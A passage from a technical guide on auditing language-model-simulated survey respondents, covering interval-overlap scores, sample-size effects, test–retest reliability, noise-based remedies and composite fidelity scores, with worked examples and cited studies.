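*L* = min(*u*₁, *u*₂) − max(*l*₁, *l*₂)

and the score is

CIO = ½ × [*L*/(*u*₁ − *l*₁) + *L*/(*u*₂ − *l*₂)]

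Identical intervals score 1, while those that do not meet score below 0, and the score falls as the gap between them widens. Snoke and colleagues use this measure together with the standardised difference, which is the absolute difference between the real and synthetic estimates divided by the standard error of the real estimate.

For the gap in B, the calculation has four steps.

1. The real gap has a standard error of 2.90 points, so its 95% interval runs from 35.99 to 47.34 points.
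2. The simulated gap has a standard error of 1.96 points, and its interval runs from 71.15 to 78.85.
3. *L* is 47.34 − 71.15, or −23.81. Dividing by the two widths gives −2.10 and −3.09, so the CIO is −2.6.
4. The standardised difference is 33.3/2.90, or 11.5.

The same file does very well on other analyses.

| Analysis | Real people | Simulated respondents | CIO | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
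| Share who say yes to B | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Average number of yes answers per person | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Share who say yes to both | 40% | 48% | −0.30 | 5.2 |
| Gap in B between people who say yes and no to A | 42 points | 75 points | −2.6 | 11.5 |

The average scale score depends only on the totals for each question, so it matches the real data even though the simulated answers are too closely related. But that excess correlation changes the share of people above a cut-off on the same scale. A researcher who classified everyone with two yes answers as a high scorer would find 48% high scorers instead of 40%.

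No sample should be expected to reach a CIO of 1. When the two intervals are equally wide, a 95% CIO equals 1 minus the standardised difference divided by 3.92. Estimates from two independent samples of real people differ by 1.13 standard errors on average, so the human floor averages about 0.71. A correct generator fitted to the reference records would average about 0.80. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions* (2025) suggests that analysts take values above about 0.5 as a sign of similar inferences, but roughly one in six estimates from a second sample of real people would fall below that. A pass mark of 0.29 would accept 95% of such estimates.

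An auditor who averages scores over many coefficients also has to choose how to treat negative scores. Little and colleagues count them as zero, as do Nasution and colleagues. Suppose four coefficients score 0.8 and a fifth scores −2.6. The average is 0.12 if the negative score is kept and 0.64 if it is counted as zero, so an auditor should state which version the report uses and list the lowest-scoring coefficients.

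### How sample size changes the verdict

The next table keeps the percentages in the running example fixed and changes only the number of people. The last column shows a better simulation, with a gap of 45 points and intervals as wide as the real ones.

| People in each file | CIO, simulated gap of 75 points | CIO, simulated gap of 45 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 100 | −0.11 | 0.91 |
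| 1,000 | −2.6 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | −10.5 | 0.07 |

Intervals narrow as samples grow, so interval overlap can be poor in a large survey because of errors that may be too small to matter, while the intervals in a small survey can overlap despite a serious error. An error of 33 points with 50 people in each file gets a better overlap score than an error of 3 points with 10,000 people in each. The standardised difference has the same weakness.

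This also happens within a single survey, because some groups are small. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares groups in a survey wave that included 401 Black and 589 White respondents, but only 51 unemployed respondents alongside 563 in full-time work. If a simulation were off by 0.2 standard deviations on both gaps, the CIO would be about 0.21 for race and 0.65 for employment, ignoring survey weights and assuming that the real and simulated intervals are equally wide for each gap. An auditor who ranked the comparisons by CIO would wrongly conclude that the model reproduces the employment gap more accurately.

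A separate problem is that the width of the simulated interval depends on how many respondents the researcher chose to generate. With 1,000 real people and 100,000 simulated ones, the CIO for the gap in B would fall from −2.6 to −18.9, even though neither estimate had changed. The standardised difference would stay at 11.5, since it uses only the real standard error. CIO also does not distinguish intervals that are too narrow from those that are too wide, a weakness that *On integrating the number of synthetic data sets m* (2022) points out. If the real and simulated estimates are equal, a simulated interval scores 0.75 whether it is half or twice as wide as the real one. An auditor should therefore generate as many respondents as the reference sample has and report the widths of both intervals.

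Overly narrow intervals are the more dangerous fault for anyone who publishes from simulated data. Hou and Wang calculate that if 45% of a population would say yes but a model says yes 50% of the time, a nominal 95% interval contains the true share 81.4% of the time with 100 simulated answers and only 10.9% with 1,000. Repeated answers to one prompt can also make an interval too narrow if the software treats them as separate people. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers from a model for each described situation and grouped them when calculating standard errors, much as it grouped several answers from the same human participant.

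An equivalence test handles sample size better than a pass mark for CIO, because small samples make the test inconclusive instead of making the file look good. The auditor first decides how large an error would be acceptable, say 10 points. The file passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the real and simulated estimates lies within 10 points of zero. In the running example, the interval is about 28 to 39 points, so the file clearly fails. With 100 people in each file, even two samples of real people could not pass, because the interval for their difference would extend 21 points either side of the estimate. With 1,000 in each, a perfect simulation would pass a little more than half the time.

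The acceptable error needs to be small compared with the effect. The Lithuanian employee study used such a lenient scale for its indirect effect that a file with no indirect effect scored almost as well as data from real people.

### Signs, sizes and intervals

One score cannot show whether an estimate has the wrong sign, exaggerates a real effect, or is merely uncertain. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* describes an alternative to CIO called the sign, significance and overlap match, which is the share of estimates that agree in sign and statistical significance and whose intervals overlap. This share is easier to interpret than an average CIO, but it still combines different faults, so the gap in B would count as a failure even though its sign is right. Reporting the share of matching signs, the ratio of the simulated size to the real size, and the two intervals separately is more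 useful. For the gap in B, the sign matches, the ratio is 1.8, and the intervals do not overlap.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the characteristics of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, including party and ideology, and generated 30 simulated respondents for each. The simulated respondents rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The real survey had ratings for eleven of these groups.

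Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one. This is a lenient test, because a standard deviation measures how much people differ, not how uncertain their average is. Bisbee and colleagues then ran 22 regressions, one for each of the eleven groups in each of the two years. Each regression combined the real and simulated records and included a term for each characteristic that measured the difference between its real and simulated coefficients. Of the simulated coefficients, 48% differed significantly from the real ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. Coefficients that both differed significantly and had the opposite sign were therefore about 15% of the total, though later papers sometimes report the 32% as a share of all coefficients.

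Coefficients for ideology were close to the real ones, those for party were often too large, and those for characteristics with a less obvious political meaning were much less accurate. The 48% is a poor measure of the size of the errors, because with thousands of respondents even a small difference can be statistically significant.

The same study shows how such errors affect survey planning by calculating how many people a new survey would need to detect that partisans' preference for their own party had grown since 2012. In the real data, the increase was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, which requires 129 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. In ChatGPT's answers, the increase was 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, which requires only 16 people. A researcher who trusted the simulation and interviewed 16 people would have about a 15% chance of detecting the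 real increase. The simulated effect had the right sign, but it was too large and its spread was too small, and both errors reduced the recommended sample.

The model is long obsolete, so these percentages don't predict how current systems would perform. Its successor, GPT-4, also exaggerates effects. Hou and Wang reanalyzed 578 main effects from psychology and management experiments for which both human and GPT-4 estimates exist. Averaged over the original papers, GPT-4's effect was larger than the human effect 68.4% of the time. Ignoring signs, it was above the human confidence interval in 51.8% of the comparisons, inside it in 34.4% and below it in 13.8%.

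In a second collection, of US survey experiments, GPT-4's effects were larger only 52.9% of the time. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the observed effects in the main published test, but the calibration slope was 0.56, so predicted effects 10 points apart corresponded to observed effects only 5.6 points apart on average. A researcher could use these predictions to choose which messages to test first, but not to decide how many people to recruit.

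### Six simulators and a pilot of 74 people

The ranking of methods can also depend on what the auditor compares. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. The researchers treated 74 respondents as a pilot sample and tried to simulate the other 1,392.

The main outcome was each person's discernment, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. Choi and colleagues correlated discernment with twelve characteristics, such as age, political orientation and trust in intuition. The profiles included all twelve, so this tests associations between profile and answers.

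Two of the methods used only a prompt, one with all 36 claims in a single call and the other with a separate call for each claim. Two more added the complete answers of five pilot participants as examples. The last two trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the pilot data. One version generated its answers as text, and the other had an added component that chose among the answer options directly.

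| | Agreement of correlations | Matching signs | Size ratio | Error in distribution | Correlation with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one call | 0.56 | 7 of 12 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, separate calls | 0.80 | 10 of 12 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Examples, one call | 0.51 | 7 of 12 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Examples, separate calls | 0.61 | 11 of 12 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Trained, text answers | 0.60 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
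| Trained, direct choice | 0.85 | 11 of 12 | 1.28 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The first column is 1 only if all twelve simulated correlations equal the real ones. The size ratio divides the average simulated correlation by the average real one, ignoring signs. The error in distribution is the average distance, in points on the rating scale, that discernment scores would have to move for the simulated distribution to match the real one. The last column shows how well the simulated scores follow the real scores of the same people.

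Training with direct choice ranks first on structure, distribution and correlation with individuals, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure. Giving examples in one call ranks second on distribution and last on structure. The plain prompt in one call produces correlations of about the right average size, with a size ratio of 1.07, but only seven have the right sign, about as many as expected by chance.

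Separate calls gave more accurate correlations than a single call, with or without examples. This is compatible with the earlier finding that separate calls lose associations between answers, because each of these correlations is between a profile field and a score.

Choi and colleagues also tried a correction called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the average answer in the pilot and adds a weighted difference between the model's average for everyone else and its average for the pilot participants. The real averages were 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones. The correction clearly improved the averages for the plain prompt in one call, from 1.77 and 3.45 to 2.12 and 3.08. It made them worse for the prompt with examples and separate calls, from 2.02 and 3.13 to 2.11 and 3.07. After correction, all four prompted methods had almost the same averages, which suggests that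 the corrected figures came mostly from the pilot. The correction changes an estimate but not the simulated records, so it could not repair any of the correlations.

The method that appeared best may not be. Its interval for the agreement of correlations was 0.76 to 0.89, which overlaps the interval of 0.71 to 0.85 for the plain prompt with separate calls. These intervals reflect variation among the people being simulated but not the choice of pilot participants or the randomness of training, and Choi and colleagues ran each method once. Among the 215 conservatives, the same method's agreement fell to 0.40, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.65. They also did not compare the methods with an obvious baseline, calculating the twelve correlations directly from the 74 pilot participants without any simulation.

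### From single questions to life histories

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SSDataBench, the broadest test so far for comparing simulated populations with real ones. Xie and colleagues tested 15 language models against seven data sources, four of which follow people over time. The sources include the General Social Survey, the US census and Understanding Society, a British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly.

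The benchmark covers five kinds of pattern:

- the distribution of one variable
- the association between two variables
- the prediction of an outcome from several variables
- the distribution of life-event sequences, meaning the order in which events such as marriage and parenthood happen
- the association between those sequences and other characteristics

The models received few details about each person and tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simple types. Averages can still be accurate when this happens. A simulation might have the right average age at marriage and at first birth while giving nearly everyone the same order of school, job, marriage and child. Anyone studying people who became parents before marrying, or who returned to education later, would have few records to analyze.

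Hou and Wang report pass rates close to zero for the distributions of life-event sequences. They caution that a pass rate depends on sample size as well as accuracy, since a statistical test on a large survey will detect even small differences. The result is therefore good evidence that the sequences were wrong, but not of how wrong they were. Xie and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training on social science data makes the simulated populations more realistic.

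Other tests suggest that complicated effects are harder to reproduce than simple ones, but more information about each person can help. Hou and Wang describe a set of psychology and management experiments in which three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another factor. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) ran the same regressions on human and simulated answers about retirement. Simulated people built from demographics alone reproduced the main effects. Only those given the person's other survey answers also reproduced interactions among three variables, and even they missed the main effects for risk tolerance. An auditor should therefore run the most complicated analysis that users will need.

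Newer models have the same problem when they are given only aggregate statistics. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash such statistics and asked them to write records of hip fracture patients. The records matched the statistics in the prompts to varying degrees, but their correlations and regressions, which the prompts did not supply, differed substantially from the real ones.

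### When the overall score and the analysis disagree

Snoke and colleagues compared general and specific utility measures on the same synthetic files. The two kinds of measure mostly agreed for the Scottish Health Survey, where the researchers ran four regressions predicting poor mental health, two for men and two for women. The file made with regression models had the highest median confidence interval overlap (CIO) in all four, from 0.70 to 0.87, and the file of independent draws had the lowest, from 0.28 to 0.59. A propensity score test with all pairwise interactions gave the same ranking.

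The independent draws scored above 0.5 in both regressions for men, although that file contains no associations. Many of the regressions' dozens of coefficients were probably close to zero in the real survey or had wide intervals. A simulation's CIO is therefore not evidence that it reproduces any relationships if independent draws can reach the same value.

The results for the 1901 census of Edinburgh were less reassuring. The next table compares three ways of making the synthetic households. Lower propensity score ratios and higher CIO are better.

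| | Decision trees | Normal models, transformed | Normal models, untransformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score ratio, logistic regression | 7.9 | 67 | 11 |
| Propensity score ratio, classification tree | 3.6 | 11 | 34 |
| Median CIO, predicting work status | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Median CIO, predicting disability | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Median CIO, predicting number of rooms | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.57 |

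The file made with decision trees scores best on both propensity score tests but does worst in two of the three regressions, mostly because of the coefficients for marital status. A fault in one variable can barely change a score that averages over the whole file and still ruin every regression in which that variable is important.

The untransformed file has the opposite problem. It contains impossible negative values, but its CIO is above 0.8 in the first two regressions. Those regressions closely resembled the models that generated the file, so the right coefficients were built into it. The regression for number of rooms did not closely resemble those models, and both files made with normal models did worse on it. The maker of a simulation can also tune it to a known result, so an auditor should choose at least one analysis that nobody used to develop the simulation.

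Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar conflict in simulated respondents. They used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested eleven interventions meant to influence beliefs and behaviour on climate change. Three small, older models predicted each participant's answers. Li and Ji measured the average error in those answers and, separately, the error in the estimated effect of each intervention. An intervention's effect is the difference in answers between people who received it and people who did not.

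The language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, only slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary regression models. Their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10 across countries, models and prompts.

Choosing the prompt by its accuracy on individuals made the estimated effects of interventions less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The most accurate prompt, which included examples of similar respondents, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate-friendly behaviour, the error rose from 8 to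 44 points. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason from values and beliefs to behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently improve accuracy on individuals.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that prompt changes that improve agreement with individuals can worsen the match to the overall distribution. A researcher who plans to estimate an effect should therefore select prompts by how accurately they reproduce known effects, and use different effects for the final test.

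## Separating better structure from added noise and adjusted totals

A change of prompt or setting can improve the scores for joint structure without making the simulated people more realistic. The easiest way to do this is to make their answers more random.

In the running example, answers A and B correlate at 0.73 in the simulated file and 0.41 among real people. Suppose someone replaces a random 25.5% of the simulated answers to each question with random draws from that question's overall distribution. The totals stay at 60% and 50%. A row keeps its link between A and B only if neither answer is replaced, which happens 56% of the time, so the correlation falls to 0.56 × 0.73, or 0.41. Apart from sampling error, the two-way table now has 400, 200, 100 and 300 people in its cells, exactly as in the real survey. The ratio of counts (ROC), total variation, pMSE and Cramér's V would all indicate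 a perfect match.

The simulated people are no better than before. If the model originally gave the same answer every time, none of them would have changed their answer to B on a second run. With the noise, 22% would, because the random replacements fall on different people each time.

### Asking the same simulated person twice

Test–retest reliability is the correlation between people's first and second answers to the same question. It is 0.56 in the noisy file. In a US opinion survey that questioned people again after ten days, it was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how strongly they identified with a party.

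The agencies' measures, such as those of Snoke and colleagues, cannot detect the difference because they use only one set of answers per record, and there is no way to collect a second set for a synthetic census record. But an auditor can run a simulated respondent's prompt again and use the second set of answers to measure reliability.

1. Run every profile twice with the same settings and a fresh random seed.
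2. For each question, correlate the first answers with the second.
3. Average over the questions and divide by the same average for real people who answered twice.
4. Repeat the test with the questions reworded in the second run.

The rewording matters because a model at temperature zero usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, however arbitrary that answer is.

Reliability can also be used to estimate the correlation that would remain without random variation, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two answers' reliabilities. For the noisy file this is 0.41/0.56, or 0.73 again. If the real answers have a reliability of 0.70, their corrected correlation is 0.58, so the simulated association is still too strong.

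Higher reliability is not always better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 30 employee profiles 20 times through each of 31 models. The reliability of the scale scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and 23 models scored at least 0.78, a published figure for real people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the most repeatable, at 0.93, but had two of the lowest combined scores. Qwen3.5 397B had a reliability of 0.60 but ranked sixth of the 37 models.

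Noise could in principle explain Qwen's good score, but another of the study's measures, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, helps to check this. It divides the correlations between items from different subscales by those between items from the same subscale. Noise shrinks both by about the same proportion, so it barely changes the ratio. A common rule treats two subscales as indistinct if the ratio is 0.85 or more. Among real employees, 33% of the pairs of subscales reached this threshold, compared with 67% for the average model. Qwen3.5 397B was the only model that matched the human rate, so its low reliability does not explain its realistic structure.

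### Rigid opinions in three surveys

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested whether common remedies for overly strong associations improve the structure or only add noise, using three US surveys. In the first, 622 people recruited online gave 14 opinions on five subjects, including climate change and veterans' care, and most answered again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, with 12 questions and 856 people. In the third, 1,284 people gave their views on federal spending in five areas, and most completed a follow-up.

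Each simulated respondent had the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real participant. The open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B simulated all three surveys. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol simulated only the ten-day survey. The table gives each result as a multiple of the human value, before any adjustment.

| | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1 Sol | Second sample of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
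| Correlation across unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 | 1.01–1.20 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected and that mainly people who follow politics closely have consistent ideologies. The models instead simulated a public in which nearly everyone follows a party line. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only closed frontier model in the study, was the most extreme on every measure.

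Correcting the totals helped little. Bang and colleagues moved simulated answers up or down the scale until each question's total matched the real one. On the ten-day survey, this reduced the correlation across unrelated issues from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for Qwen, and from 2.80 to 2.43 for Gemma. (Reweighting people, the more usual correction, preserves the odds ratios, as the section on single-question totals explained.)

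Matching the totals separately within each party brought the figures down further, to 1.21 and 2.03, but some of that improvement comes from added noise. Suppose every simulated Democrat answers 6 on a seven-point scale, while a third of real Democrats answer 5. Matching the real total means moving a random third of the identical answers to 5, and a second run would move a different third. For Qwen, reliability fell from 0.62 of the human level when matching the overall totals to 0.52 when matching them within parties.

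### Remedies that work by adding noise

The usual remedies are a higher sampling temperature, an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and a longer backstory. The next table shows how they performed with Qwen on the ten-day survey, after the researchers matched the totals within each party. Bang and colleagues report one error for the whole correlation matrix. The RMSE in the table is that error divided by the square root of 91, since there are 91 pairs of questions. "Made consistent" means that the researchers concentrated each simulated person's probabilities on the most likely answers.

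| | RMSE of correlations | Correlation across issues (human = 1) | Reliability (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.17 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Best instruction against stereotypes | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Life-story backstory | 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Profile only, made consistent | 0.27 | 1.66 | 0.94 |
| Life-story backstory, made consistent | 0.24 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
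| The researchers' own method | 0.18 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Second sample of real people | 0.12 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The life-story backstory has the lowest error of any simulation, and its correlation across issues is almost exactly right. But its reliability is less than half the human level, and once the answers are consistent, the correlation returns to 1.65 times the human value. An auditor who looked only at correlations would miss this and choose the life-story backstory. All the remedies left Qwen's reliability at 33% to 59% of the human level.

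The noise would mislead anyone studying changes of opinion. Over ten days, 8.1% of real people's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. With the remedies, 14.9% to 18.1% of Qwen's answers crossed it between two runs, although nothing had happened between the runs to change opinions.

Even for a single survey, adding noise will rarely produce the right joint distribution, because the original errors differ in size. Suppose two unrelated issues correlate at 0.10 among real people and 0.20 in a simulation, while two related questions correlate at 0.50 and 0.60. Enough noise to correct the first correlation halves both, so the second falls to 0.30, well below the 0.50 among real people. In the two surveys with several questions per subject in Bang and colleagues' data, correlations within a subject were 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level, which was less inflated than those across subjects.

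Not every model has this problem with noise. Gemma's answers were already concentrated on a few options, and most remedies left both its reliability and its excess correlations high. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were at least as repeatable as real people's. These models' main fault is rigidity, which is easy to see in an ordinary correlation matrix.

### Giving each simulated person stable differences

Bang and colleagues' own method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives different opinions to simulated people with the same profile, and each person's opinions stay the same when the model answers again. This supplies some of the covariance within profiles that separate calls leave out.

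1. Draw extra characteristics at random for each person. These are an interest in politics (25% high, 35% medium, 40% low), the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a deviation from the person's party on each subject. People with high interest never deviate, while those with low interest deviate on about four subjects in five.
2. Write these into the prompt, for example that the person's views on taxes are "noticeably more conservative" than those of most people with similar politics. Then read the model's probability for each answer.
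3. Sharpen the probabilities by raising them to the power 1/0.15 and rescaling them. A 60–40 split between two answers becomes about 94–6, so two draws agree 88% of the time instead of 52%.
4. Move the answers along the scale until the totals match the real ones within each party.

The researchers chose the settings using half of the ten-day survey and kept them for the other two surveys and for Gemma, changing only the names of the subjects. They compared methods by estimating each one's error at 90% of human reliability, which removes the advantage of random answers. The table again gives the RMSE per pair of questions.

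| | Second sample of real people | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day survey, Qwen | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Ten-day survey, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Spending survey, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Spending survey, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

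The new method has the lowest error in all six comparisons, though its lead is uncertain on the spending survey. It closes 18% to 66% of the gap between the best alternative and the human floor. With Qwen, 7.4% of the method's answers crossed the midpoint between runs, close to the human rate of 8.1%. With Gemma, only 0.4% did, so the answers were far too stable.

Further tests suggest that the stable differences cause the improvement. Replacing the political characteristics with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's RMSE on the ten-day survey from 0.18 to 0.22, so a longer prompt alone was not enough. Leaving out the sharpening improved the RMSE to 0.16 but reduced reliability to 0.54 of the human level.

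It is less clear how much of this is due to the language model. The researchers also applied the random deviations directly to the probabilities from the plain profiles, without describing them in the prompt. At 90% of human reliability, Qwen's RMSE was then 0.18, nearly as good as with the full method. Gemma's was 0.26, about as bad as with the profile alone, so Gemma needed the descriptions. In either case, the deviations are random draws unrelated to the real participant's opinions, so the method can make a population more realistic without making any particular simulated person more accurate.

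Giving deviations in the prompt also works only for the subjects named there. When the prompt gave deviations for three of the five subjects, Qwen's correlations between the other two and the rest of the questionnaire were 1.53 times the human level, compared with 1.55 for the plain profile. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each deviation to every question on its subject, which raised the correlations within subjects to about twice the human level. With totals matched within parties, its RMSE was 0.23, worse than the 0.20 from a simple instruction against stereotypes.

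The method also reduced Qwen's exaggerated response to news stories but did not eliminate it. In an experiment that came with the spending survey, news stories on a subject shifted real respondents' opinions on that subject by 0.10 standard deviations. They shifted the opinions of Qwen's plain profiles by 0.64 and those of its Latent-Predisposition Personas by 0.39 to 0.48, depending on how the researchers processed the answers. All three surveys concern US politics, where party is the main division, so the results may not carry over to consumer research or to countries with many parties.

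### How an average score hides a bad component

Agencies and researchers often combine several measures into one score. A common choice is the unweighted average of the one-way ROC, the two-way ROC and the confidence interval overlap (CIO), with negative overlaps counted as zero. The table applies this score to the running example, using the gap in B between people who say yes to A and those who say no as the regression estimate.

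| | One-way ROC | Two-way ROC | CIO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated file | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Independent draws | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Second sample of real people | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Simulated file with added noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The file with no association scores 0.55 because its totals are correct, which gives it a full mark on the first component and much of the second. The noisy file scores higher than real people. The overall score also depends on which analysis is used to calculate the CIO. If it were the average number of yes answers, where the simulated file scores 0.95, that file's overall score would rise from 0.54 to 0.85.

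Little and colleagues, who used this average in their comparison with census samples, acknowledge that combining different measures may not be optimal. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Synthetic Data Generation* (Little, Elliot and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of UK census records, reports scores of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.51 on the three components for the decision-tree software Synthpop. The equal average is 0.78, although the confidence intervals from regressions overlap by only half (a CIO of 0.51). DataSynthesizer has a higher average than the neural network CTGAN, 0.60 against 0.58, but a lower CIO, 0.37 against 0.41, so someone who chose by the average might pick the worse file for regressions.

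The study's overall score adds a fourth component, 1 − 4 × pMSE, which stays high even for poor generators. DataSynthesizer scored 0.94 on it, although its pMSE was nearly 300 times the value expected from a correct generator. A fourth generator, TableGAN, produced so little variation that the researchers could not calculate a CIO, so they left the CIO out of its average. This gives TableGAN an overall score of about 0.35. Counting the missing CIO as zero would lower it to 0.26.

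Two files with similar averages can also differ greatly on pairs of variables. Nasution and colleagues used several methods to generate records of 10,000 bank customers. TabDDPM and one version of TabbyFlow had utility scores of 0.82 and 0.80, but their average errors over pairs of variables, measured separately, were 2.4% and 8.0%.

In the Lithuanian employee study, one component of the combined score, the indirect effect, decided which language model ranked first. MiniMax M3 scored 0.814 overall and MiniMax M2.7 scored 0.809. M2.7 was better on single-question distributions (0.83 against 0.71) and correlations (0.81 against 0.76), and the two were about level on two other components. M3 ranked first because it scored 0.998 on the indirect effect, compared with 0.76 for M2.7. But the real answers of the same employees scored only 0.71 on that component, so a near-perfect score is partly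 due to luck. If scores on the indirect effect were capped at 0.71, M2.7 would lead by 0.80 to 0.76.

An auditor who needs a single number can apply the same cap to every component, so that an unusually good result on one measure cannot make up for a failure on another. Requiring the file to pass on every component and reporting the lowest result first is safer. Reliability should be one of the components, because an auditor cannot distinguish the noisy file from a good one using the other measures.

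### Reading the pattern of results

The pattern of the separate results suggests what to investigate. The table below is best read from the top, because wrong totals can distort the scores for pairs, and wrong pairs can distort the scores for triples. One file may have several of these faults.

The evidence for the repairs varies. Huang and colleagues' proof supports reweighting, but they tested training on complete questionnaires only with small models. Adding stable differences has worked mainly with open-weight models on US political surveys. After any repair, the auditor should score the file again on every measure, against real people whose answers were not used in the repair.

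| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals fail, but odds ratios are close to the real ones | Wrong tendencies on single questions | Score the file before and after reweighting | Reweight to reliable totals |
| Totals pass, pairs are too strong | The model infers too much from the profile, or answers along one dimension | Measure how much variation the profile explains, and compare correlations within profile groups | Add stable individual differences, or train on complete questionnaires |
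| Totals pass, pairs are too weak | Separate calls have lost the links within profiles, or the answers are too random | Run the profiles again; low reliability suggests noise, and normal reliability suggests missing links | For noise, lower the temperature; for missing links, use one call or include earlier answers in the prompt |
| Pairs pass, triples fail | Associations are right on average but wrong within particular groups | Score the pairs separately in each main group | Give fuller profiles, or train on complete questionnaires |
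| All pass, but answers change too much on repeat | Noise or adjusted totals conceal exaggerated associations | Make the answers consistent and score the pairs again | Replace the noise with stable individual differences |

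## What a passed audit says about questions nobody has asked

An audit requires real people's answers to the questions being simulated, but someone who already has those answers has little reason to simulate them. A critic can therefore object that an audit certifies the simulation only for questions that people have answered.

The objection is especially strong for joint structure. Suppose an auditor knows the real table for A and B in the running example, and adds a question C. As with A, 60% of people say yes to C, and 40% say yes to both C and B. The share who say yes to both A and C could still be anything from 30% to 60%, so their correlation could be anywhere from −0.25 to 1. The range is this wide even though the auditor knows all three totals and the joint shares for two of the three pairs. For a question nobody has asked, an auditor would know neither the total nor any joint share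 with another question.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for replacing human answers with simulated ones without correction. The model's training data must not include the questions, and its errors must not change the averages on which the analysis depends. The second condition is nearly circular, because a researcher who could show that it held for a new question would no longer need the simulation. High accuracy does not guarantee that it holds. In one test the paper cites, a model's labels were right 90% of the time, yet a regression on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The paper also cites a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, only one of which had tested the models on new scenarios.

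### When related questions count as evidence

On a more hopeful view, accuracy on related questions is evidence about new ones. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* makes this view precise. Its method works as follows for a 95% confidence interval on a yes/no question.

1. Collect real answers to *m* questions similar to the new one, and simulate answers to each of them.
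2. For each question, calculate an interval from the first *k* simulated answers and check whether it contains the real result.
3. Choose the largest *k* for which no more than 2.5% of the intervals miss, at that size and at every smaller one.
4. Simulate *k* answers to the new question and report the interval.

With *m* similar questions, the interval for the new question will contain the true share with a probability of at least about 0.95 − √(2/*m*). That is 81% for 100 questions and 91% for 1,000. These minimums hold for any model, because a poor model gets wider intervals.

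The guarantee assumes that the old and new questions are independent draws from the same pool. This assumption is doubtful when researchers write a new question because the old ones don't cover its subject, as they often do. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it may not hold for any particular one. In principle, the method works for a table that crosses the answers to two questions as well as for the share of people giving a single answer. But many of the 190 pairs that can be made from 20 questions have a question in common, so an auditor cannot treat them as 190 independent draws.

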